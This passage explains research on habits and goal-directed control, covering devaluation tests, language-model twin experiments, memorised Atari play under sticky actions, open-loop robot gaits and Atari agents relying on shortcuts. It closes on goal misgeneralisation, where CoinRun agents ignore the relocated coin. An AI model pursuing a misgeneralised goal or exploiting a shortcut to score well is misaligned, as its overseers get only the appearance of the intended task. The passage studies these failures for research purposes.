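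In one of the five, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. A square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which pressing the left pedal would prevent. A square on the right did the same for the right wrist and pedal. One group practised twice with each signal, and the other group practised 33 times with each. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that this wrist would get no more shocks, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for it.

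Thirty-three trials is far less training than the rats had. The students were also told that their only remaining task was to avoid the other shock, which may have encouraged them to think about each press. But short training cannot explain all five failures, because two of the attempts used Tricomi's own task. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success with a task closer to the rats', in which people respond whenever they like instead of waiting for a signal.

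The failures also affect how researchers interpret devaluation tests on patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value, which might mean that their habits are too strong or, equally, that their goal-directed control is too weak. Gillan and colleagues point out that the test cannot show which explanation is right. De Wit and colleagues lean towards weak goal-directed control, because extra training does not produce habits in the tasks that patients do badly on.

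### What a fair test of a machine needs

Many trained programs would fail a devaluation test because they don't receive rewards after training. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the program's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Afterwards the weights are usually frozen, and the program receives only observations, such as images of a game. If an experimenter then sets the reward to zero, the program's weights and inputs stay the same, so its behaviour does too. Even a program that plans internally would persist in this case, so persistence is not evidence of a habit.

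A fair test needs an outcome that the agent can recognise. A rat can taste a pellet, but in many programs the reward is only a number in the training algorithm. If a program collects blue and red coins, though, an experimenter can make only the blue ones worthless.

Experimenters can tell a language model that a reward has lost its value. If a program receives rewards as an input and can remember what it is shown, they can show it that blue coins no longer bring any reward, in a setting without the choice that used to earn the coins. They can also retrain the program's weights on the coins alone, but the same weights are often used for many things, so this may accidentally disrupt the program's choices. To check for this, they should give a second copy equal retraining with coins that keep their value.

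Before the test, the experimenter should check that the subject knows which rewards have lost their value, for instance by offering a free choice between valuable and worthless ones. Gillan and colleagues did this with people, who had four seconds to collect coins from a screen and took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. The experimenter then runs the test without rewards or further training, alongside a copy of the agent for which nothing has lost its value.

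### Early machine versions

Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks, which are networks that carry information forward from one step to the next. The first network controls the agent's actions. The second learns a simpler policy that serves as a default. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + departure from the default policy),

where λ sets how much the two penalties count. The default network therefore absorbs whatever the agent does most often, and the main network overrides it when doing so earns enough extra reward.

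With suitable settings, the main network showed the model-based pattern on the two-step task and the default network showed the model-free one. With other settings, the agent's choices mixed the two patterns, as people's do. When the researchers simulated contingency degradation, the agent took longer to give up the action if it had trained for longer. After long training, the default network had copied the action, so the main network incurred a penalty for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. This is a good demonstration that the theory can produce the rats' behaviour, although the agent's designers built in the division into two networks.

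*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts that Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the two-step task as text to GPT-3, an early large language model, which showed signs of model-based planning. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the question of what such a result can show about any model still matters.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines a language model called Centaur, lists three things an agent needs for the two-step task. It must learn gradually from feedback, use the way actions lead to states, and remember its choice until the outcome arrives. But a program could show the model-based pattern without learning gradually or working out the value of any action. It could store the four entries in the right-hand column of the table above and look up what to do after each trial. This program would go wrong if the experimenter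 swapped the common and rare transitions and left the program's entries unchanged. Moskovitz and colleagues used a version of the task with such swaps, but a signal announced each one, so a program with eight stored entries could handle that version too.

Schulz and Scheuber make the same objection to devaluation tests. The tasks are simple and can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about the process behind it. Language models can also produce the expected result by drawing on training text that describes habits and the experiments on them.

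### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment to address both problems. They want to know whether a machine could help explain compulsive behaviour, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. Their design compares weak goal-directed control with excessive habit, the two explanations that devaluation tests on patients leave open.

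The experimenter would train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues for rewards, one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If either copy keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results on three further measures.

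| | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | After silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding after brief and long training alike | Poor | Still keeps responding |
| Excessive habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Intact | Becomes sensitive to devaluation |

To check whether text alone could produce the result, Schulz and Scheuber add a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, given a written description of the training history. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If it does not, the training probably added something, provided the told copy has shown on another task that it can use such a description.

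The strongest evidence would come from silencing, in which the experimenter switches off the part of the network that leads directly from cue to response and leaves the text the agent reads unchanged. Any change in behaviour would then have to come from inside the network. Damaging the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained rats was a similar intervention, and its result matches the bottom row of the table.

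Nobody had run the experiment when Schulz and Scheuber published their proposal. The main obstacle is that silencing requires separate parts for habits and goal-directed control, which are likely to be entangled in current language models. The agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest to having separate parts, since its default network can be removed, but they tested it with contingency degradation, not devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber also do not say how the agent would encounter the outcome without the cue or the response, which the silent version of the devaluation requires.

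The told copy and the comparison between training lengths could be run without separating anything. They would show whether long training makes an agent less sensitive to devaluation and whether a description has the same effect, but not which of the two explanations is right. Even these limited tests would be new. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced similar states in them, and none used a told copy.

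### Twin models with the same rewards

A November 2026 experiment, reported in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), did use identical copies of a model to study what happens when rewards stop depending on its answers. It adapted a design from research on learned helplessness. In the original experiments, two dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one could end them by pressing a panel. Using identical copies of a model avoids the other differences that always exist between two dogs.

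Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and a game in which it answers A or B twice. Earlier training had taught the model to answer B and then A. In each pair of copies, one earned a reward 90 percent of the time for that sequence and 10 percent of the time for any other. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B.

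Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the B–A sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. Their twins gave it in 634, and more often answered A twice, which avoided the penalty. The twins had undergone a kind of contingency degradation, in which a learned response no longer affects the reward, and they largely gave up the response. However, training adjusted their weights throughout, so a purely model-free learner could have done the same.

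Schulz mainly wanted to know how fast the copies would learn something new. Each copy kept only its weights and trained on a similar game with different answer words. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 points on a scale where a full reward is 100. Most of this difference came from a benefit to those copies rather than harm to their twins, because the twins learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards in the first game.

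Much of the benefit could have come from practising one sequence repeatedly. When Schulz trained further copies on the same answers without the individual rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the unrewarded copies, compared with 3.81 for the originals. Schulz therefore fixed the answers in advance in a second experiment. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards always followed B–A in only one of them. That copy learned a new task faster in every pair. Its probability of giving the correct sequence rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points more than the other copy's.

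It is still unclear why. Unlike random rewards, rewards that follow one answer push the weights in a consistent direction, but Schulz leaves open whether consistency alone would be enough.

No outcome lost its value in either experiment, so the results do not show whether answering B–A had become a habit. Testing that would require a different game, because the model is never shown its reward and so could not learn that an experimenter had made an outcome worthless.

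## Memorised Atari play and walking without sensors

The timed script in the corridor took no input from its surroundings and still won the prize on every training run. Open-loop policies like this have also scored well on two AI benchmarks for learning, one using Atari games and the other using simulated robots.

### Why the same moves always produced the same game

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. A program receives the screen images and the score, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions.

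The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so programmers had to find other ways to make games unpredictable, as Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015). Some games used a random-number routine that always started from the same stored value but drew a new number on every frame, even during the title screen. People take an unpredictable time to start playing, so each game began at an unpredictable point in the sequence. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

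A program need not supply any of this variation. The original Arcade Learning Environment started each game in the same state, and a program can repeat its moves to the exact frame, so the same actions always led to the same outcome. If someone recorded the actions of a player who watched the screen closely and played them back, the recording would get exactly the same score while ignoring the screen. A score in this setting therefore cannot show that a player uses what it sees.

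### The Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It stores its past games as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen and points that followed. Each node therefore stands for the complete history of the game up to that moment.

In each new game, the Brute follows the best path it has found so far, with an occasional random action. When the game ends, it works backwards along the path it took and updates the value of each action:

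*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + the largest *Q*(*h′*, *b*) over all actions *b*,

where *h* is the history before action *a*, *h′* is the history after it and *r* is the number of points the action earned. Actions that the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity, so in a deterministic game *Q* is the best total it has actually achieved from that point on.

Suppose the Brute's best game so far earned 500 points, and a random action halfway through the next game leads to a total of 540. The backward pass raises the value of every action on the way to that point, and from then on the Brute plays the 540-point game by default. The model-free agent in the lever example needed dozens of presses to learn the value of pressing, but the Brute needs only one try because the same action after the same history always has the same result.

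In the experiments by Machado and colleagues, a game lasted up to 18,000 frames and the Brute chose one of 18 actions every five frames, so it could not try all 18³⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences. The method works because single actions rarely matter much in most Atari games, so small changes to the best sequence so far often produce a better one. The Brute also explores less at points it has visited often, which makes its opening moves mostly fixed.

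*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a less selective search than the Brute's. Its program, written without knowledge of the Brute, copied the game Frogger at every frame and explored each of the five available actions. Getting one block further across the water, for a score of 9, took at least 1,320 extra simulation steps and 23 minutes. The search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

The Brute did much better. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

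### Sticky actions

To stop programs from succeeding this way, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the environment. At every frame, the environment carries out

- the agent's new action with probability 1 − *ς*,
- the previous action again with probability *ς*.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* sets the stickiness, *ς*, to 0.25. This is the probability that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. A repeat matters only when the agent has chosen a different action, so a memorised sequence with *k* changes of action runs exactly as stored with probability 0.75ᵏ. This is about 24 percent for 5 changes, 0.3 percent for 20, and 3 in 10 trillion for 100.

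A player who watches the screen barely notices the same disturbance. If the agent keeps asking for its new action, that action starts exactly *d* frames late when the environment repeats the old one *d* times and then accepts the new one. The probability of this is

*ςᵈ* × (1 − *ς*).

With a stickiness of 0.25, there is no delay 75 percent of the time, a delay of one frame 19 percent of the time and a longer delay 6 percent of the time. The average delay is *ς*/(1 − *ς*), or a third of a frame, which is less than a hundredth of a second. (The formula printed in the paper has its two factors swapped, which would make the average delay three frames.)

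The 0.3 percent chance applies only to an exact replay, and a sequence that runs slightly late may still score well. But each delay can leave the player's character a little out of place, and a stored sequence cannot correct for that.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods on five games, with and without sticky actions. One, DQN (deep Q-network), is a neural network that learns cached values from screen images. The other, Sarsa, learns them from hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each program played for 50 million frames, or about nine and a half days of continuous play. The table gives the average score over the last 100 games, averaged across 24 runs (5 for DQN).

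| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 62 to 100 percent, Sarsa's by at most 19 percent and DQN's by at most 11 percent.

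Even without noise, the Brute beat the other two only on Asterix and Space Invaders. Its worst game was Freeway, in which the player repeatedly guides a chicken across a busy road. The Brute managed about one crossing per game, compared with 32 for DQN, probably because it treats every history as separate, so nothing it learns about the first crossing helps with the second.

The same weakness explains why the Brute collapses under sticky actions. It learned from scratch with the noise switched on, rather than replaying a sequence stored in the noise-free game. Its tree records screens as well as actions, so it could in principle take a different branch after a delay, which technically makes it a closed-loop policy. But because the delays are random, it rarely sees the same long history twice, and it soon reaches a point that is not in its tree and has nothing to guide its next action. DQN,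 by contrast, can treat a new screen much like a similar one it has seen before.

The table therefore compares methods of learning. It does not test whether a particular trained program has memorised its moves. That test requires training the program without noise and then adding noise. Hausknecht and Stone did this in 2015 with two neural networks produced by simulated evolution. One had evolved in the deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences. The other had evolved with a random action on 0.5 percent of its choices. They tested both on 61 games. In one test, the environment sometimes repeated the last action, an early form of sticky actions, which greatly reduced the memorising network's scores but had very little effect on the other's.

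A lower score under sticky actions does not always indicate memorisation, because delayed actions can also hurt a player that responds to the screen. In *Dopamine* (2018), Castro, Moitra and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its later refinement, Rainbow, although Rainbow stayed ahead. The Brute's memorisation is evident from the size of its loss compared with the losses of other programs on the same games.

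The test can also miss a fixed routine. Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that only ever chooses one action. For such a policy, *k* in the formula above is 0, so the routine always runs as stored.

### Why a random start is not enough

Researchers had already tried simpler remedies. One was to begin each test game with a random number of idle actions, so that the program took over at an unpredictable moment. Another was to start from a position picked at random from a recording of a person's game.

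Under both methods, the game is still deterministic after the start. A program could store one sequence of actions for each possible start, identify the start from the opening screens, and then ignore the screen. The opening would act like the ethologists' sign stimulus, triggering a routine that runs to the end. Hausknecht and Stone used between 0 and 499 idle actions, so a program would need at most 500 sequences, which a computer can easily store. Machado and colleagues concluded that programs like the Brute still perform well under both methods.

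Random idle starts disrupt a program that has memorised just one sequence. They changed the scores of Hausknecht and Stone's memorising network in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero both times. They also greatly lowered the scores of the network that had evolved with random actions, which Hausknecht and Stone took as a sign that random starts may be too harsh. But that network had not evolved with random starts, so it may have been unprepared for them.

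Starting agents from points in a person's game also makes scores hard to compare across starts. An agent can earn 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in one that starts near the end.

Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences throughout the game, but it can be unfair to a careful player. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping over the edge. A random action could send the agent over without warning. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the previous action will probably stop in time.

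Varying how long each action lasts is closer to using sticky actions, but the agent cannot respond to events until the current action has finished.

### Turning a memorised game into a policy

Memorised sequences can also be a useful first step in training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a program that searches for a high-scoring sequence and then uses it to train a policy that can cope with noise.

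During the search, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping together screens that look alike. It picks a situation, restores the game to that exact saved state and takes up to 100 random actions. It adds any new situation it reaches to the archive, along with the list of actions that led there, and replaces a stored list when it finds a better one.

The stored sequences beat the average human score on all 55 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. In Freeway, the sequences reached the maximum score of 34, so the Brute scored only 1.1 because it searched poorly, not because the game requires feedback. The sequences also outscored the best learning algorithms on 84 percent of the games, but that comparison favours the sequences because they did not have to deal with sticky actions.

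Ecoffet and colleagues then trained neural networks on 11 of the games with sticky actions switched on, using the stored sequences as demonstrations. Each network practised the end of a demonstration first and then started from earlier and earlier points. The trained networks beat the average human score on all 11 games. They scored higher than the stored sequences on seven games, the same on Freeway and lower on three. In Montezuma's Revenge the score rose from 24,758 to 43,791, while in Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The gains may not be due to feedback alone, since each network learned from the results of ten searches and training improved the score further.

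### Recent use of sticky actions

By 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues considered random idle starts outdated and left out results that relied on them alone when identifying the best previous scores. Researchers still use sticky actions, although other test settings vary. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) evaluated several algorithms related to DQN on 57 games with sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions. It notes that in most research with sticky actions, agents still get only the actions that matter in each game, which should make the task easier.

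*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested how agents cope with changes to a game's appearance or rules. It turned sticky actions off for the main evaluation, so that random delays would not obscure the effect of each change, and also reported results with them on. Turning them off is reasonable here, because changing what happens in a game can itself expose a memorised sequence.

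*STORI* (2025), which classifies types of randomness in test environments, points out that sticky actions affect only the parts of a game that the agent can influence. The rest stays as predictable as before. Agents trained with sticky actions can still rely on shortcuts, as the Atari agents in the next section do.

### Walking to a preset rhythm

The Brute needs a game that repeats itself exactly, but some open-loop policies can cope with a less predictable world. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested whether robots could move forwards using only a preset rhythm. Each joint has a target angle that swings back and forth over time:

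target angle = *a* × sin(*θ* + *φ*) + *b*.

Here *a* sets the size of the swing, *b* sets its centre and *φ* shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase *θ* advances with time, at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not. The formula does not depend on where the robot is or whether it is falling over, so a computer could calculate all the targets before the robot takes its first step.

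The finished policies had about a dozen adjustable numbers, which an optimisation algorithm chose. It tried 30 combinations at a time and used the total reward from each run to choose the next 30. Policies trained with the learning algorithm PPO had roughly 800 times as many adjustable numbers, and those trained with another algorithm, SAC, had 27,000 times as many.

The simplest case is the swimmer, a simulated chain with two joints. In Raffin and colleagues' published code, both joints swing 0.62 times a second, and the second trails the first by a twentieth of a cycle. Without this lag, the joints moved together and the average score fell from 356 to −82.

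Raffin and colleagues compared the preset rhythms with PPO, SAC and two other algorithms on five simulated tasks. PPO and SAC train neural networks that read the robot's sensors at every step. The researchers trained each method ten times, for a million steps each time. The table shows average scores, including scores for rhythms trained for three million steps.

| Task | Preset rhythm | Preset rhythm, triple training | PPO | SAC |
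|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

With equal training, the preset rhythm did about as well as PPO overall, beating it on three tasks and losing on two. PPO's scores and margins of error are identical for the hopper and the walker, so one set may be a copying mistake. SAC scored roughly two to four and a half times as high as the rhythm on every task except the swimmer.

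The results for the hopper and the walker are the most surprising, because both robots have to keep their balance. Raffin and colleagues note that one might have expected balancing to require feedback.

However, a separate controller does use feedback, measuring each joint's current angle and speed to calculate the force that will move it towards its target angle. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. They observed that the forces looked periodic, so a second set of preset rhythms might be able to replace the controller, but they did not try this. The experiment therefore shows only that the choice of movement can be open-loop.

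### Faulty sensors, pushes and a real robot

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the trained policies in three ways. They added random noise to one sensor, made the sensor fail by fixing its output at zero or at a large constant value, and pushed the robot in random directions about 50 times per run.

SAC's performance dropped quickly when the sensor was noisy or broken. PPO held up better but also got worse. The preset rhythms were unaffected because they do not use the sensor. The low-level controller needs measurements, but in the published swimmer code it takes them directly from the simulator, so noise in the policy's observations would not affect it.

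When SAC was trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and coped much better when the noise returned. Ordinary SAC had therefore come to depend on an input it didn't need for a good score. Using feedback is not always an advantage, because a policy can respond to signals that do not help it.

The pushes did worsen the preset rhythms' performance. An open-loop policy cannot detect a disturbance, and Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover from a fall. They suggest combining a preset rhythm with feedback, as other researchers have done.

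The last test used a four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and a preset rhythm in simulation to move forwards as fast as possible, then ran each ten times on the real robot.

| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Preset rhythm | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC was faster in simulation but kept only about 5 percent of its speed on the real robot. The preset rhythm kept 65 percent and produced the fastest walk on record for that robot. It would move the robot 1.8 metres in five seconds, compared with 20 centimetres for SAC.

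A fixed routine can therefore be sturdier than a learned policy that uses feedback, but this test does not show that feedback caused SAC's failure. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands. The simulated robot could follow them because the simulation left out how the motors behave, but on the real robot they produced jerky movements that could damage the motors. A sine wave is smooth by design, and a feedback policy limited to smooth commands might also have transferred well. Raffin and colleagues also left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulation during training, to compare the two methods without them.

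### Comparing other scores with an open-loop baseline

Preset rhythms are useful as a baseline, a simple method to compare other methods against. On the ant task, the preset rhythm scored 1,235 and PPO scored 796. PPO's network reads the sensors and may well respond to them, but its score is no evidence that this helps it walk, because a policy that ignores the sensors scored higher.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, used another test of how much an agent can achieve without observations. A trained agent chose its first 15 actions normally, then a separate model predicted each later action from the previous ones, without further observations. In a task where a simulated cheetah runs, each episode had 250 actions, so the separate model chose the last 235.

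These blind sequences still earned reward, especially in the running tasks. A standard file-compression algorithm did almost as well there as the trained model, although it contained no information about running. Saanum and colleagues used it to favour actions that would add little to the size of the compressed file, which mostly meant continuing the pattern of the first 15 actions. With a simulated fish that had to swim, random actions earned more reward than the trained model's predictions until the researchers let the agent choose the first 25 actions.

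Beating an open-loop baseline proves less than it might seem to, because the baseline shows what one open-loop policy can achieve and the best possible one may score much higher. On the ant task, SAC's 4,514 is well above the rhythm's 1,235, but the rhythm reached 2,130 with three times the training, and a more complicated preset sequence might do better still. In Freeway, the Brute's score of 1.1 would have been a very misleading baseline, since a stored sequence can score 34.

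A more direct check is to compare the trained policy with a recording of its own actions. An experimenter could record one run, then replay the actions many times with fresh random disturbances, such as sticky actions or small pushes. The experimenter would also run the policy under the same disturbances with its sensors working. If the policy scored much higher than the recording, the difference would be due to feedback, because the recorded actions came from the same policy but could not adjust to the disturbances.

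## Atari agents that fail when the game is made easier

Sticky actions force a player to watch the screen, but an agent can score well by watching the wrong part of it. This happens in Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents had learned to position their own paddle based on where the opponent's was.

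In Pong, the opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but doesn't make it right. A move is right if it gets the agent's paddle to the ball. In ordinary games the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball's height, so agents that rely on the shortcut win easily. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents could not catch the ball.

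Another variation, called "lazy enemy", keeps everything visible, but the opponent freezes after hitting the ball and moves again only when the agent has returned it. The frozen paddle marks where the ball was, so an agent that uses it to position its own paddle tends to move to the wrong height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained with PPO beat the normal opponent by about 18 points and lost to the lazy one by about 15, out of a largest possible margin of 21.

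Researchers often look for shortcuts with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. These maps do not show how the network uses those parts. In Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, all of which a good player would attend to. But an agent could use the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim or to estimate where the ball is, and the map might look the same. Freezing the paddle helps to separate these uses, because it would make the agent miss the ball only if the agent relied on the paddle to locate it.

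Delfosse and colleagues also built agents, called SCoBots, that people can edit. These agents calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance from a paddle to the ball, and a decision tree uses those relations to pick an action. After the researchers removed the distance to the opponent's paddle from the relations, the agents learned to play Pong without the shortcut.

### The argument for easier games

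Researchers had already shown that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of their training games. But people also do worse when a game gets harder, so that result doesn't show whether the agents relied on a shortcut or learned the right skills but not well enough for a harder game.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplifications, defined as variations that people play at least as well as the original. A player who can cross a road between moving cars should be able to cross it when the cars are parked. If an agent's score collapses on a simplification, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and it is more likely that the agent learned a shortcut.

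### Editing a game while it runs

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that changes the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, some memory cells store the cars' colours and others control their movement. Setting every colour to zero turns all the cars black.

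Some changes, such as the lazy enemy in Pong, take more work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells and immediately overwrites any change to one of them. HackAtari compares the ball's position from one step to the next, and keeps writing the paddle's old height into the other cell while the ball is travelling towards the agent.

The 2025 study used 32 variations of 17 games. Three of them make the game easier in obvious ways:

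- In Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can cross safely.
- In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between floating blocks of ice, and the variation lines the blocks up and stops them moving.
- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to reach her joey, and the variation removes the monkeys that punch her and the coconuts they throw.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from screen images: DQN, three of its refinements, PPO, and IMPALA, which trains a more complex network on experience from many parallel copies of the same game. They also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25, so memorised sequences of actions are unlikely to explain their scores. None were trained on the variations.

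### How far the scores fell

Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. The table shows average scores for three of the agents and the study's human participants, first on the original game and then on the variation. The agents' averages leave out their highest and lowest quarters of scores. i-DQN is a recent refinement of DQN.

| Game and variation | PPO | i-DQN | IMPALA | People |
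|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, static ice | 301 → 9 | 6,198 → 0 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 13,525 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
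| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues first subtracted the score of a player who acts at random:

change = (gain over random on the variation − gain over random on the original) ÷ gain over random on the original.

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO scored 38.6 points more than random on the original and 5.6 more on the variation, a drop of 85 percent. People's gain over random rose from 5.4 to 8.4, an increase of 55 percent, but they still lost to the lazy opponent by 12 points, only slightly better than PPO's 15. The percentages compare each player's gain on the variation with its own gain on the original, so a large increase does not mean that people played well.

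IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from images. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, but its average across all the variations stayed above that of professional game testers. In Pong, the change lowered its score by only three points, so training on the game does not always produce the shortcut.

Some simplifications helped the agents. When the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000. Another Freeway variation, which stops the cars at the edge, reversed the earlier Freeway pattern. PPO improved from 31 to 39, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11, so a single variation doesn't reliably show whether an agent can cope with stationary cars.

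### How good is the human comparison?

The human results come from an online study of 15 games with one variation each. Blüml and colleagues report 128 participants, although they give 134 and 160 elsewhere in the paper. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a score, and then played its variation for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but makes robberies more valuable. They fell further in Ms. Pac-Man, and Blüml and colleagues attribute this drop to tiredness or to routes that did not suit the new maze. These two variations are not clear simplifications by the study's definition.

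Everyone played the variation last, and no comparison group played the original twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Frostbite or Kangaroo but could explain three extra points in Pong. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents' weights were frozen.

For the human study, the researchers picked variations on which most agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to do well. The study therefore confirms that such cases exist, but it cannot show how common they are. The full set of 32 variations is a better guide to that, although more than half have no human scores.

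### Other explanations for a low score

The altered screens were also unlike anything in the agents' training data. A neural network can respond almost arbitrarily to unfamiliar images, so an agent that would otherwise choose sensible actions might fail because it can't recognise what is on the screen. This probably happened in Boxing, where turning the player red lowered PPO's score by about 100 points without changing the rules. An agent that received only the shapes of the objects, without their colours, scored 96 both before and after the change.

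Unfamiliar images are a weaker explanation for the agent's failure against the lazy enemy, because every object in that version of Pong looks the same as before. But the combinations of positions are new, and the network might respond badly to those too. The shortcut explanation predicts something more precise, that the agent's paddle will go to the height of the opponent's frozen paddle. An experimenter could test this by freezing the opponent at several heights.

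The gap between people and agents also partly reflects what people knew before they started. People know from everyday life that a parked car won't run anyone over, but the agents had never encountered a stationary car. Training also gave the Pong agents little reason to rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle, since both cues led to nearly the same moves. Someone watching the three controllers in the corridor had the same problem, because the record fitted every explanation equally well.

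An agent that does rely on a shortcut may still not be following a fixed routine. The Pong agent keeps adjusting to a moving paddle, so its policy is closed-loop, like the corridor's cue-response rule. In Freeway, an agent could score zero by waiting for stationary cars to pass, which would look much more like a fixed routine, or by moving up and down aimlessly, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

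The failure in Kangaroo has a different explanation. Agents had learned to earn points by punching monkeys, and the variation removes the monkeys. *HackAtari* reports that PPO scored zero even when trained on this variation from the start, for 10 million frames, while people averaged 12,200. The agent apparently never found the way to the joey, so we can't infer much from its failure about which cues it uses.

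### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Researchers have to look at what an agent does when it fails to distinguish these failures. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

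Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many of these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

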